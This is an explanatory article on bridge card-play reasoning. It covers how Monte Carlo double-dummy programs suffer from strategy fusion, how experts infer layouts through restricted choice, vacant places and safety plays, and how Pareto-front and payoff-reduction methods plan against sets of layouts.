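| First player, on lead | ♥6, ♦6, ♣8, ♣7 |
| Opponent | ♠2, ♣9, ♣3, and either ♥4 or ♦4 |

There are no trumps, and the first player knows everything except the suit of the four. If she leads the ♣8, the opponent wins with the ♣9 and leads the ♠2, forcing her to discard. If the four is a heart, she should discard the ♦6, and her ♥6 and ♣7 will win the last two tricks. If it is a diamond, she should discard the ♥6 instead. She always gets two tricks when the cards are visible, but when the four's suit is hidden she has to guess, and a wrong guess loses a trick, so she averages 1.5.

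She could have avoided the guess by leading her two sixes first. Both win, so she gets two tricks wherever the four is. But with the cards visible, every opening lead is worth two tricks in both layouts, so PIMC scores a six no higher than any other lead.

The example shows that a move can be best in every possible deal and still be wrong. Leading the ♣8 ties for best in both deals when the cards are visible, but it loses half a trick when they are hidden. The slides state the principle that such a move must be right, which sounds even safer than averaging, and then withdraw it.

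### Why more samples do not help

Long and colleagues stress that strategy fusion occurs no matter how many layouts the program examines. A larger sample brings each score closer to its average over all the layouts, but line C's average is 100%, which is wrong.

More sampling can even make the choice worse. Line C scores 100% in every sample. If line D works in 90% of layouts, it also scores 100% in about 59% of five-layout samples, and the program then has an even chance of choosing it. With 50 layouts, D ties with C only about 0.5% of the time, so the program almost always chooses C, the worse line.

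Larger samples do fix a different problem, which is that small samples can miss rare layouts. Cazenave and Ventos describe a hand in which careful play always avoids losing a spade trick. Careless play can lose one only if one particular defender has all four missing spades, including the jack, which happens in about 4.8% of deals. A sample of 50 layouts contains no such deal about 9% of the time, and the program then finds no benefit in careful play. A sample of 500 almost always includes some.

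To remove strategy fusion itself, the program has to plan some of its later moves without seeing the hidden cards. Arjonilla and colleagues do this by delaying the double-dummy solver for several moves.

### When the wrong score leads to the wrong card

An inflated score does no harm if the program would have played the same card anyway. Long and colleagues give two conditions for strategy fusion to cause a mistake. One part of the game must contain two choices, each of which wins in the layouts where the other loses, and another part must contain a move that is guaranteed to do better.

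The guess after line C meets the first condition, and line D meets the second. If line D always failed, PIMC would still score C at 100% and choose it. That estimate would be wrong, but declarer would lose nothing by playing C, because A, B and C each really succeed 50% of the time.

The version in which D works 90% of the time shows that the better move does not have to be certain. Its real value only has to be higher than C's real value and lower than C's inflated score. The fault can go unnoticed for long stretches of play when these conditions are not met, either because the program has no better line available or because it scores that line highly enough to choose it anyway.

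### Averaging over clairvoyance

Russell and Norvig called PIMC "averaging over clairvoyancy" in the second edition of their textbook. Long and colleagues quote them as saying that, in a simple example, the method suggests a course of action that "no sane person would follow". The name recalls Howard's clairvoyant, whose answers a decision-maker would pay for. PIMC values each card as though the clairvoyant will answer every question for free as soon as declarer has played it.

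*Stochastic and Partially Observable Games* gives an example that takes place over three days. Road A always leads to one pot of gold. Road B leads to a fork, where one branch leads to two pots of gold and the other to being run over by a bus. On day 1, you can see that the gold is on the left branch, so you should take road B and go left. On day 2, you can see that it is on the right branch, so you should take road B and go right. On day 3, you can't tell which branch is which. Road B was better on both other days, so a person who averages over those cases takes it again.

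If each pot of gold is worth 1 and the bus is worth −100, PIMC scores road B at 2 and road A at 1. On day 3, however, road B is worth −49, the average of 2 and −100. The EVPI at the fork is 51, and choosing road B over road A loses 50 on average. In card play, the scoring rules limit the loss on one contract, but PIMC itself does not.

*Game playing* concludes that averaging an action's values over the actual states is wrong, because the action's value depends on what the decision-maker knows. The hidden-state value is also an average, but it averages the payoffs of one complete strategy, such as "take road B, then go left", which is worth 2 in one state and −100 in the other. PIMC averages the result of going left in one state with the result of going right in the other, but choosing the turn that way on day 3 would require knowing the state.

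Long and colleagues accept that such criticisms are technically correct, but they were puzzled that programs using the method had reached expert strength in bridge, since a fundamentally wrong approach should not play that well.

### A contract that looks certain

Strategy fusion can also mislead a program before the play starts. Cazenave and Ventos give these hands, in which each x is a low card:

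| Hand | Spades | Hearts | Diamonds | Clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy (North) | K J 10 7 | A K Q | A K Q | x x x |
| Declarer (South) | A 9 8 6 | x x x | x x x | A K Q |

Hearts, diamonds and clubs provide nine certain tricks. Four spade tricks would give declarer all 13, but the queen of spades is missing. Declarer can finesse against either defender, so this is another two-way guess. A declarer who can see the queen always wins four spade tricks, even when one defender has all five missing spades. PIMC therefore counts four spade tricks as certain.

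Cazenave and Ventos put the real chance at 50%. Declarer can do slightly better by playing the ace first and then finessing against West. This wins if West has the queen or if East's only spade is the queen, a total chance of 52.8%. Playing the other suits first might improve the odds further by giving declarer a clue about the spades.

The inflated estimate matters in the auction because GIB also used double-dummy results to choose its bids. For each possible bid, it dealt hands that fitted the auction so far, used its bidding rules to predict how the auction would continue, solved the final contract double dummy and averaged the scores. On the hands above, the choice is between a no-trump contract for all 13 tricks and one for 12. On the lower of bridge's two scoring scales, the 13-trick contract scores 1,520 if it makes and −50 if it fails by one trick. The 12-trick contract scores 990,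 or 1,020 with an extra trick.

| Contract | Average double-dummy score | Real expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 13 tricks | 1,520 | 779 |
| 12 tricks | 1,020 | 1,006 |

With these two hands in view, a program that relies on double-dummy averages bids for all 13 tricks and gives up about 226 points on average. It overestimates the 13-trick contract by 741 points, which is the EVPI of the guess in spades. It overestimates the 12-trick contract by only 14 points, because a wrong guess there loses just an extra trick.

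### Opponents who see every card

The error described so far comes from letting declarer see the defenders' cards. The double-dummy solver also lets the defenders see declarer's cards, which can make declarer's score too low.

Arjonilla and colleagues show this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The first player can leave the game for a payoff of −0.6, or choose rock, paper or scissors. The second player then chooses without seeing that choice. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If both players choose at random, the first player's average payoff is 0, so playing is better than leaving.

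PIMC solves each choice with everything visible, so the second player answers rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, and all three score −1. Leaving scores −0.6, so the first player leaves and needlessly loses 0.6. This is also strategy fusion, since the second player gives three different replies in positions it cannot tell apart, but here it makes the first player's prospects look worse than they are.

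In bridge, a PIMC score can be too high or too low, depending on which side's lack of information matters more. When the defenders have nothing to guess, as with the missing queen of spades, the score is too high by declarer's EVPI.

Cazenave and Ventos give an example in which this fault makes declarer throw away a useful card. West is winning tricks with low clubs, and declarer has to discard from the South hand. PIMC may throw the king of spades, because the king always loses to the ace double dummy. But at the table, declarer could later lead a low spade from dummy towards the king. East, who has the ace but cannot see the king, might play low, and the king would win.

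Keeping the king is never worse in this comparison, and it gains a trick whenever East makes a mistake. If East would play low one time in five, keeping the king gains an average of a fifth of a trick. The double-dummy solver sets that chance to zero, so PIMC gives both discards the same score and may choose either.

The problem is more serious when perfect defence would defeat the contract in every sampled layout. If the program counts only whether the contract makes, every card scores zero and it has no basis for choosing between them. Ginsberg observes that human declarers often try to set the defenders problems that exploit their lack of information. A declarer in a hopeless contract can still look for the line on which a defender is most likely to go wrong. Counting tricks instead would let the program rank some cards above others, but setting a trap would still not improve a card's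 score, because the simulated defenders never fall into one.

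## How expert players reason from assumed layouts

PIMC gives each card a score averaged over many layouts, while human experts tend to explain their plays by naming layouts. Ginsberg observes that an expert asked about a line of play will often say something like "I was playing for West to hold the spade queen". The words after "playing for" describe the set of layouts in which the expert expected to make the contract.

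### Choosing between sets

If only making the contract matters, the value of a line of play is the total probability of the layouts in which it wins. Declarer therefore chooses a card by comparing the sets of layouts in which each line wins. Ginsberg's expert, asked for more detail, says that one line needed each opponent to have exactly three hearts, another needed West to have the queen of spades, and the second was more likely. With nothing else known, six missing hearts divide three-three 35.5% of the time, and West has the queen half the time.

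A line that wins in both sets is better still. If declarer can test the hearts without losing the lead too often, and take the spade finesse only if the hearts divide badly, declarer makes the contract about 68% of the time (0.355 + 0.645 × 0.5, treating the two chances as independent).

In these terms, PIMC's mistake with line C was to count two sets of layouts as wins, those where West holds the queen and those where East does, although no single plan wins in both. Ginsberg later built this distinction into GIB's declarer play.

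### Counting vacant places

To compare sets, declarer needs the probability of each layout. Before the auction, each defender has 13 places for cards, and a missing card is equally likely to be in any place that is still vacant. Suppose the queen, jack, nine and eight of spades are missing. The chance that West has exactly the nine and eight and East the queen and jack is

13/26 × 12/25 × 13/24 × 12/23 = 6.78%

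If West has the jack as well, leaving East with only the queen, the chance is 13/26 × 12/25 × 11/24 × 13/23 = 6.22%. The even division is slightly more likely because each card dealt to West leaves one fewer place in that hand for the next.

| Division of four missing cards | Number of layouts | Chance of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–2 | 6 | 6.78% | 40.7% |
| 3–1 | 8 | 6.22% | 49.7% |
| 4–0 | 2 | 4.78% | 9.6% |

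The same count works in the middle of a deal. Suppose dummy has K 9 6 2 of hearts and declarer has A J 8 7 3. Declarer leads low to the king, and both defenders play low. Declarer then leads low from dummy, and East plays the last missing low heart, leaving only the queen. West has shown one heart and so has 12 vacant places, while East has shown two and has 11. Playing the ace wins if West has the queen, which happens 12 times in 23, or 52%. Finessing with the jack wins the other 48%.

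This calculation is valid only because every other heart has appeared. A defender with the queen and a low heart plays the low one, so the hearts defenders choose to play are not a random sample of the hearts they hold.

A difference of 12 to 11 is easy to overturn. A *weak two-bid* in spades shows a six-card suit and few high cards. If West opened with one, and declarer and dummy have five spades between them, East has only two. West now has 13 − 6 − 1 = 6 vacant places and East has 13 − 2 − 2 = 9. East holds the queen 60% of the time, so declarer should finesse. The American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) gives the same advice for an *overcall*, a bid made after the other side has opened. Declarer should expect the overcaller's partner to be longer in the other suits, an inference that helps most when two lines of play are nearly equal.

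### Reading the bids and plays

Becker (2026) writes in *Bridge by Steve Becker* that a fine declarer often seems to see every card, and attributes this to inferences from the bidding and the early plays. In Becker's example, East has bid spades and West leads the nine of spades against five diamonds. The nine must be West's highest spade, so East has the king and ten. Declarer should cover the nine with the jack, because playing low loses the contract.

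Most inferences are less certain than that. A convenient way to handle them is the odds form of Bayes' rule, which Boonstra and Meester (2025), in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes*, use to weigh evidence of cheating at bridge:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its chance under the other. In GIB's example, where West did not play the king, the ratio was 1/5, which turned even odds into 5 to 1 against.

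Bids can be strong evidence of who holds the missing cards. Players measure a hand in *high-card points*, counting 4 for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack, for a total of 40 in the pack. An opening bid at the lowest level usually shows about 12 or more. Suppose declarer and dummy have 25 points but no kings, East opened the bidding, and West leads a queen that shows the jack as well. The four kings make up the remaining 12 points, and East needs all of them for the opening bid. Declarer should therefore not finesse against West for any king, even if the finesse looks natural.

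An opponent's bid can also be nearly useless as evidence. In a deal from ACBL's *More inferences from the opponent's actions*, declarer and dummy have three quarters of the high cards, West has overcalled in spades, and declarer would like to know who has the queen of clubs. The overcall doesn't show that West has every missing high card. West has six good spades and an outside ace, so the overcall would be about equally sound with or without the queen. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the bid hardly changes the odds that West has the queen.

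A player who does not bid also reveals something about their hand. Pavlicek, in *Counting by Declarer*, describes a contract of four spades in which East, who never bid, has already shown two aces. With a third, East would probably have bid or doubled, so declarer should place the missing ace with West. In the same deal, East wins an early trick and leads a low diamond towards declarer's K 8 7, with J 4 in dummy. Pavlicek advises declarer to decide whether to play the king by asking which holding East would lead from. Leading from the queen would risk letting declarer make a contract that would otherwise fail, while leading from the ace would be attractive, so declarer should play the king.

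Some of these clues come from agreements between partners. Boonstra and Meester describe partnerships that lead their lowest card from a suit with an honour (a high card such as an ace or king) and their second-lowest from a suit without one. A two can't be anyone's second-lowest card, so a player in such a partnership who leads a two must have an honour in that suit, unless the two is a singleton (the only card they hold in it). Defenders must disclose these agreements, so declarer can draw the same inference as the leader's partner.

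Pavlicek combines several clues in another deal. South plays four spades after East opened with a weak two-bid in hearts, and must not lose a trick to the jack of diamonds. When declarer has to play diamonds, he knows from the other suits that East has four of the six missing diamonds and West has two, so the probability that East has the jack is 4/6. But East has shown the ace and king of hearts, and would have been too strong for a weak bid with the ace of diamonds too. If West has that ace, only one of West's diamonds is unknown, and the probability that East has the jack rises to 4/5. Declarer leads a diamond towards dummy's king. If West plays a low diamond, West's other diamond must be the ace, so East has the jack and the finesse against East is certain to work.

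All of this depends on how the defenders think. Pavlicek infers from one early discard that East started with five spades, then warns that an expert East might make the same discard from a shorter holding to mislead declarer. fredfreddo's *Bridge and Mixed Strategy, an Example* describes a deal where West can beat four spades by one trick, for 100 points, by playing the ace of clubs. When West plays a low club instead, declarer concludes that West does not have the ace and plays the jack from dummy rather than the king. A West who foresees this can play low while holding the ace. If declarer plays the jack, the contract fails by four tricks and West's side scores 400. If declarer plays the king, the contract makes and West's side loses 620. By these figures, playing low with the ace scores better on average than playing the ace if declarer would play the jack more than about 71% of the time,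 and its advantage grows as declarer draws the inference more reliably.

### Restricted choice

The best-known inference from a single card arises when a suit's queen, jack and two small cards are missing. In an example from bridge-tips.co.il (2022), dummy holds K 10 5 4 of spades and declarer holds A 7 6 3 2. Declarer plays the ace, West plays low, and East plays the queen. Declarer then leads a low spade, and West plays the other small card. Declarer must decide whether to play dummy's king, hoping to drop the jack from East, or finesse the ten, hoping West has the jack.

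The choice between the two remaining layouts depends on how likely each layout is and how likely East was to play the queen in each. The layout probabilities alone make the king a slight favourite, by 6.78 to 6.22.

| Layout | Prior chance | Chance that East plays the queen | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| East had the queen alone | 6.22% | 1 | 6.22% |
| East had queen and jack | 6.78% | 1/2 | 3.39% |

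East had to play the queen if it was alone, but might have played the jack if holding both honours, since they are equal in value. The finesse therefore wins 6.22/9.61, or 65% of the time. Bridge players call this *restricted choice*, the principle that a card is more likely to have come from a holding that left its owner no alternative. *Restricted Choice*, a lesson for players, tells readers who dislike the theory simply to play as if the fallen honour were a singleton.

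The figure of 1/2 is an assumption about East, but the success rate of always finessing does not depend on it. Across all deals where East drops the queen or the jack, the finesse wins whenever the honour was a singleton, which is 12.44 times in 19.22, or 65%. If East always plays the queen from queen and jack, and declarer knows this, declarer can raise the overall chance to 68% by playing the king after a queen and finessing after a jack.

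The rule has exceptions because the prior odds can change. Suppose the bidding has shown that West has six hearts and East has two. West has also shown two small spades, which leaves five vacant places. East has shown one spade, which leaves ten. The odds are now 2 to 1 that East has the jack, and halving them for restricted choice makes the guess even. If West has seven hearts and East has one, the king is the better play, by 11 to 8.

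Miller and Sanjurjo (2019), in *A Bridge from Monty Hall to the Hot Hand*, show that restricted choice is the likelihood ratio in the odds form of Bayes' rule and also solves the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other doors to show that it has no prize. The host could have opened either of the other doors if the contestant's door has the prize, but only one if it doesn't, so the odds are 2 to 1 that the prize is behind the remaining door. The bridge writer Phillip Martin uses the same show to illustrate the common mistake of treating information that someone chose to reveal as though it had come up at random. The contestant's chance of having picked the prize stays at one third because the host meant to show a losing door. It would have risen to one half if he had opened one of the other doors at random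 and happened to find no prize.

### Assuming what the contract needs

So far declarer has assumed a layout because it is likely. Players also assume a layout, even a quite unlikely one, when the contract would fail without it.

Bernard Magee Bridge's *Assumption* (2026) describes a four-heart contract in which South has three certain losers, including the ace of diamonds. South must win every trump trick, which requires a successful finesse against the king of hearts in East's hand, and must also guess which defender has the ace of diamonds. East passed as dealer and has already shown the ace and jack of clubs. With the king of hearts and the ace of diamonds as well, East would have had 12 points and opened the bidding. South therefore assumes that East has the king of hearts and concludes that West has the ace of diamonds.

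Is that wishful thinking? Some invented probabilities show why it isn't.

| King of hearts | Ace of diamonds | Chance | Play West for the ace | Play East for the ace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | West | 0.2 | Makes | Fails |
| East | East | 0 | Fails | Makes |
| West | East | 0.6 | Fails | Fails |
| West | West | 0.2 | Fails | Fails |

East has the ace of diamonds 60% of the time, so a declarer who considers only where the ace is likely to be will play East for it and never make the contract. Playing West for it makes the contract 20% of the time. The last two rows don't affect the choice, because declarer fails in them whatever happens in diamonds. In general, if every line of play needs some condition *N*, the chance that a line succeeds is P(*N*) × P(success | *N*). P(*N*) is the same for every line, so it doesn't affect the comparison, even if it is tiny.

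Defenders reason the same way. In fredfreddo's deal, South makes four spades with the ace of clubs, so the defenders have to assume that South doesn't have it. South promised a certain strength in the bidding, so on that assumption South must have the ace and king of diamonds.

Declarer should use the assumption to choose a play without coming to believe it. In the table, West still holds the king of hearts four times in five. The method also misleads when an available line does not need the card to be where declarer assumes it is. *bridge*, a newspaper column, says that a declarer who needs a card to be well placed must usually assume that it is, but then presents a contract of four hearts that may succeed whichever defender has the missing card, provided declarer can work out which. A declarer who simply assumes that East has the card will not look for such a line.

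The argument also fails when some defeats lose more points than others. Suppose declarer in four spades can accept defeat by one trick, for −100, or play for a lucky layout. Playing for the layout scores 620 if it exists, because the contract makes, and −200 if it doesn't, because declarer goes two down. The gamble risks 100 points to gain 720, so it raises the average score only if the lucky layout has a probability above 12%, whereas any chance would be enough if only making the contract counted.

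### Safety plays and the scoring method

A *safety play* gives up some chance of an extra trick to guard against a bad layout. In Bradmetz's example of A J 3 2 opposite K 9 5 4, playing the ace and then low towards the king and nine guarantees three tricks and wins four 20% of the time. Leading low towards the jack wins four tricks 37% of the time, but occasionally wins fewer than three.

The first play is safe because leading towards K 9 lets declarer respond to the next defender's card. If that defender began with four or five cards and plays low, the nine wins. If the suit divides three-two, the nine may lose, but the king then draws the last missing card and the jack will win. Leading towards the jack fails to win three tricks if the jack loses to a singleton queen, because the other defender then has all the remaining cards.

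Suppose the contract is four spades, this is a side suit, and declarer needs three tricks from it. An extra trick raises the score from 620 to 650, and failure lowers it by 720. Compared with the safety play, the finesse gains 30 points about 17% more often, an average gain of 5 points, but loses 720 in 2.83% of deals, an average loss of 20. On total points, the safety play is better by about 15.

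Teams playing a match compare their scores on each deal and convert the difference to *International Match Points* (IMPs), on a scale that shrinks large differences. A difference of 30 points becomes 1 IMP, and a difference of 720 becomes 12. On this scale, the finesse gains an average of 0.17 IMPs from extra tricks and loses 0.34 from failed contracts, so the safety play is still better.

In a *pairs tournament*, many pairs play the same deal, and each is ranked only by how many of the others it beats, so a margin of 30 points is as good as one of 720. Against rivals in the same contract who choose the safety play, the finesse comes out ahead more often than behind, by at least 14 percentage points. Declarer should therefore finesse, even though this risks a contract that the safety play was certain to make.

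Raising the stakes can also reverse the choice. With A K Q 4 3 opposite 10 2 and four tricks needed, playing the top cards wins four tricks 86.4% of the time and five 35.5% of the time. Leading low to the ten wins four 92% of the time but never five. In an ordinary contract of four hearts at the lower scoring scale, leading low is better by about 0.2 of an IMP. If the defenders have *doubled* the contract, the penalty for failure and the reward for extra tricks both increase. An extra trick is then worth 3 IMPs instead of 1, and Bradmetz calculates that playing the top cards is better by about 0.4 of an IMP.

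At pairs scoring, a play that wins fewer tricks on average can still be the better choice. With A J 9 4 opposite K 3 2, playing the king and then finessing the jack wins more tricks on average than finessing the nine. But finessing the nine does better in 22.6% of deals and worse in only 18.3%. Finessing the jack has the higher average partly because it gains two tricks in one layout, which counts as only a single win at pairs.

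Five of the 2,013 suit combinations that Bradmetz studied have no best play at pairs. In each, one play beats a second more often than not, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. The payoff at pairs depends on both the layout and what declarers at other tables choose.

These refinements are usually small. Across the contracts Bradmetz examined, the play with the best chance of winning the required tricks is wrong for a team match about 6% of the time. Even then, the play with the best average number of tricks differs from it by only 0.13 IMPs on average.

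Rigal (2026), in *The Aces on Bridge*, reports a case from the World Team Championships in which good judgement led to a bad result. Five declarers played in five clubs with A K J 5 3 of clubs in dummy and 8 6 4 in hand. Each led a club to the ace and failed, because West had all five missing clubs. Playing low from dummy on the first round would have guarded against this layout, unless West had played a higher club at once. But Rigal points out that this safety play loses an IMP about one time in three, while West has all five clubs only one time in 50. Saving the contract would gain 10 or 12 IMPs, so the safety play gains at most 0.24 of an IMP per deal on average and loses about 0.33. The declarers' play was therefore slightly better, although it seems wrong with all four hands in view.

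### The poker player's range

Poker players describe an opponent's possible hands as a *range*, a set of hands with a weight for each. In Texas hold'em, where each player has two private cards, suppose you have a pair of queens and an opponent raises. You judge that the raise means a pair of aces, a pair of kings, or an ace and a king. There are six ways to hold a pair of aces, six to hold a pair of kings, and 16 to hold an ace with a king. Your opponent therefore has a pair that beats yours in 12 of the 28 combinations, or 43%.

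If this opponent always raises with the two pairs but only half the time with ace-king, the 16 combinations of ace-king count as eight, and the chance that you are facing a better pair rises to 60%. Restricted choice halves the weight of the queen-jack doubleton in the same way. Your own cards also matter, much as known cards do in counting vacant places. If you have one of the aces, an opponent can hold a pair of aces in only three ways.

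A bridge declarer has to play the contract out, so it makes sense to play for the one layout that saves it, even if it is unlikely. A poker player can fold and lose no more chips. When most of her opponent's range, the set of hands he might hold, is too strong, the chance that he holds a weaker hand has to justify the chips needed to continue. Her opponent can also choose how often to raise with each hand to make his range hard to read, so the problem becomes one of finding an equilibrium.

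### How accurate these judgements are

The main evidence for how experts reason from assumed layouts is their own accounts of their thinking. Ginsberg reports that Chip Martel, a world champion, said experts settle close bidding decisions by imagining how the auction and play would go after each possible bid. This process resembles Monte Carlo sampling with far fewer deals, though the evidence for it here is one expert's description rather than a measurement.

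*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* tested some of the skills involved by asking poker novices, amateurs and experts to estimate the chances of three outcomes, exactly one of which had to occur. The experts' estimates were closer to the true frequencies than the other groups' were, and their totals were closer to 1. Amateurs did no better than novices, so a moderate amount of play did not seem to help.

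Amateur bridge players do badly on the more natural task of judging whether a contract will make. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, collected 2,318 forecasts from 190 players at four tournaments in Warsaw. After each auction, before the opening lead, players privately wrote down the chance that the contract would make. About 40% of the contracts they thought impossible or very unlikely succeeded, and only about 75% of those they thought certain or almost certain did. Prizes for accuracy made no difference, though they may have been too small. Declarers were no more optimistic than defenders, which counts against the idea that players overrate their own side's chances on a deal.

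Players do overrate themselves over a whole session. *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013) asked competitive bridge players to predict their results before each session and gave them feedback afterwards. Their predictions were still too high, even though they knew how they ranked against the others and remembered their past results without bias. None of these experiments asked experts in the middle of a deal how likely particular layouts were, which is the judgement that "playing for" a layout requires.

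## Computing a plan that wins against a set of layouts

Like an expert, a program can work out which sets of layouts a single plan can win against, then choose the most probable set. This takes far more computing than solving the layouts one at a time.

### Defenders who see every card

Programs of this kind usually use the *best-defence model*, which assumes that the defenders see every card but declarer does not. Frank and Basin found that expert bridge texts typically analyse the same simplified game, and they gave an algorithm for finding equilibrium strategies in it.

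Ginsberg gives three reasons for treating the defenders this way. First, the scoring favours declaring, so the side with more high cards tends to win the auction. The defenders are then short of high cards, and each can usually predict partner's hand better than declarer can. Second, the defenders can signal to each other, for example by playing an unnecessarily high card to show an even number of cards in a suit. Third, in records of human play, declarers make more double-dummy mistakes than defenders from the fourth trick onwards. On some deals declarer should exploit the defenders' uncertainty, but Ginsberg regards these as exceptions.

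If a plan wins in some layout against defenders who see all the cards, it also wins there against any other defenders, because seeing the cards only adds to what defenders can do. The plan's chance of success is therefore at least the total probability of the layouts where it beats defenders who see everything.

The true chance may be much higher. Jamroga, in *A Defense Model for Games with Incomplete Information*, argues that the best-defence model makes programs too cautious for many games, since it assumes that opponents know the full situation and the player's plans. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the player who can leave for −0.6 will still leave under this model, although playing is worth 0. In the earlier bridge example, the declarer still gets no credit for keeping the king of spades in the hope that East will not play the ace.

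Jamroga proposes a "reasonably good" defence instead, in which each opponent plays as well as possible given what that opponent knows. The supporting experiments used random two-player games, not card games. Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian frame the same question as whether a player should err towards paranoia or overconfidence. They suggest that paranoia may be less reliable when information is hidden, because opponents then find it harder to judge which move is best.

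Modelling what each player knows takes a lot of computation. Ginsberg tried it for GIB's defence by having the program deal new samples from the other players' points of view. GIB then played slightly worse, by about 0.05 IMPs a deal, because the extra work left time to examine far fewer layouts.

### Why one set of winning layouts is not enough

Suppose we value each position by the set of layouts in which declarer can win from it, working backwards from the end of play. When declarer is to play, we take the union of the sets that follow each possible card, because declarer chooses the card. When a defender is to play, we take the intersection, because declarer wins in a layout only if no defensive card beats the contract there.

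Ginsberg proves that this calculation only reproduces the double-dummy answer, although it seems to account for the hidden cards. A layout is in a union if it is in at least one of the sets, and in an intersection if it is in all of them. Whether a layout ends up in the final set therefore depends only on what happens in that layout, so the calculation solves every layout separately and stores the results together.

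The union lets strategy fusion back in, because it merges layouts in which declarer would have to play different cards.

Ginsberg's solution is to value a position by a list of sets, each containing the layouts that one plan wins against. The earlier example had four lines of play, and the contract depended on the queen of spades. Let S be the layouts in which West has the queen and T those in which East has it.

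| Line of play | Value as one set | Value as a list of sets |
|---|---|---|
| A: play West for the queen | S | {S} |
| B: play East for the queen | T | {T} |
| C: put off the guess | S ∪ T | {S, T} |
| D: the clever line | S ∪ T | {S ∪ T} |

The list {S, T} means that declarer must later choose between playing for S and playing for T, whereas {S ∪ T} means that one plan wins against both. PIMC could not distinguish lines C and D, but their lists are different.

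The rules for working backwards also change. When declarer is to play, we join the lists for all the possible cards into one list, without merging any of the sets. When a defender is to play, we take one set from the list for each defensive card and intersect these sets, repeating this for every possible combination.

### Ginsberg's theorem

Ginsberg proves that, under the best-defence model, declarer has a single strategy that wins in every layout of a given group if and only if that group lies inside one of the sets on the final list.

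The proof works backwards from the end of play, where only one layout is still possible and the result is known. Suppose the lists are correct for every position that can follow the current one.

- If declarer is to play, any strategy must start with the same card in every layout. A strategy that covers the group therefore exists exactly when one exists after some particular card. Putting the lists together keeps all of these possibilities and adds no others.
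- If a defender is to play, declarer will see the card before answering, so a strategy consists of one continuation for each defensive card. The defender knows the layout and will play a card that beats this strategy if there is one. The strategy therefore wins only in layouts where all of its continuations win, which is the intersection. Trying every combination accounts for every strategy.

Cazenave and Ventos write each set as a row of ones and zeros called a *vector*, with a 1 for each layout that declarer wins. In one of their examples, a defender can play either of two cards. After one card, declarer can choose between [0 1 1] and [1 1 0]. After the other, declarer can choose between [1 1 0] and [1 0 1]. Taking the smaller number in each position gives four results:

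| | [1 1 0] | [1 0 1] |
|---|---|---|
| **[0 1 1]** | [0 1 0] | [0 0 1] |
| **[1 1 0]** | [1 1 0] | [1 0 0] |

Two of them, [0 1 0] and [1 0 0], win only in layouts where [1 1 0] also wins, so declarer never needs them. That leaves [1 1 0] and [0 0 1]. A list with all such inferior vectors removed is called a *Pareto front*. The vector [0 0 1] wins in only one layout, but it stays because [1 1 0] loses there.

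### When the best choice depends on other branches

Keeping only the vector with the highest average at each of declarer's turns would be quicker. Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998), in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, tested such a method, called vector minimaxing. It avoids strategy fusion because it plays the same card in every layout, but it can still choose badly because of *non-locality*.

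Cazenave and Ventos illustrate non-locality with three equally likely layouts. Declarer makes an opening play, a defender answers with one of two cards, and declarer then chooses again.

| Defender's card | Declarer's next play | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X | Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | Right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Declarer should plan to play right after card Y, which wins in layout 1, and left after card X, even though after X left wins only in layout 1 and right wins in layouts 2 and 3. If declarer plans to play right after both cards, the defender always wins by playing X in layout 1 and Y in layouts 2 and 3. In vector form, [0 1 1] combined with [1 0 0] gives [0 0 0]. If declarer plans to play left after X instead, the combination is [1 0 0], and declarer wins in layout 1 whatever the defender does.

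The 2/3 chance for playing right assumed that all three layouts are still equally likely when X appears. But a defender who sees the cards and expects declarer to play right would play X only in layout 1. The correct probabilities after X therefore depend on what declarer would have done after Y, even though the defender did not play it. Restricted choice is a milder case of this, since what declarer can infer from East's queen depends on what else East could have played.

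A Pareto front solves the problem by postponing the choice. After X, the front keeps both [1 0 0] and [0 1 1]. After Y, it keeps only [1 0 0], because the alternative never wins. Combining the two fronts at the defender's turn gives [1 0 0] and [0 0 0], and the second is discarded. Vector minimaxing had already discarded [1 0 0] after X, so it wrongly values the opening play at zero and may choose a worse one.

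Frank and colleagues' better method, payoff-reduction minimaxing, first solves each layout with all the cards visible. If an earlier choice would have let the defenders beat the contract in a layout, the method changes declarer's later wins in that layout to losses. In the example, the defenders can always win in layouts 2 and 3 by playing Y, so [0 1 1] becomes [0 0 0]. The method then compares averages as before and correctly plays left after X.

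This does not always work. *Opponent-Model Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2024) gives an example with five equally likely layouts. After one defensive card, declarer can choose to win in layouts 1, 2 and 3 or in layouts 4 and 5. After the other, declarer can choose to win in layouts 1 and 2 or in layouts 3, 4 and 5. The larger set looks better each time, but the two larger sets share only layout 3, so choosing them guarantees a win in only one of the five layouts. Choosing {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2} guarantees a win in two. Payoff reduction does not help here because a declarer who saw the cards could win in every layout after either defensive card, so there are no wins to change.

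### How hard the exact problem is

The number of combinations can grow quickly. If a defender has ten possible cards and declarer has two useful continuations after each, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations to check at that turn alone. Li and colleagues credit Frank and Basin with a 2001 proof that finding declarer's best fixed plan under the best-defence model is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known efficient general method. Li and colleagues attribute this difficulty to non-locality.

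The problem gets easier if declarer may choose a plan at random. In the five-layout example, exactly one of declarer's two continuations wins, whatever the layout and whichever card the defender plays. If declarer tosses a fair coin to choose each continuation, declarer therefore succeeds half the time, while the best fixed plan guarantees only 2/5. The coin helps because the defender has to play a card without knowing how it will land. It could not improve a choice made against chance alone.

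Li and colleagues explain that Koller and Megiddo's 1992 method uses linear programming to find the best random mixture of plans. Its running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the *game tree*, the diagram of every possible sequence of moves. But the game tree for a full bridge deal is far too large.

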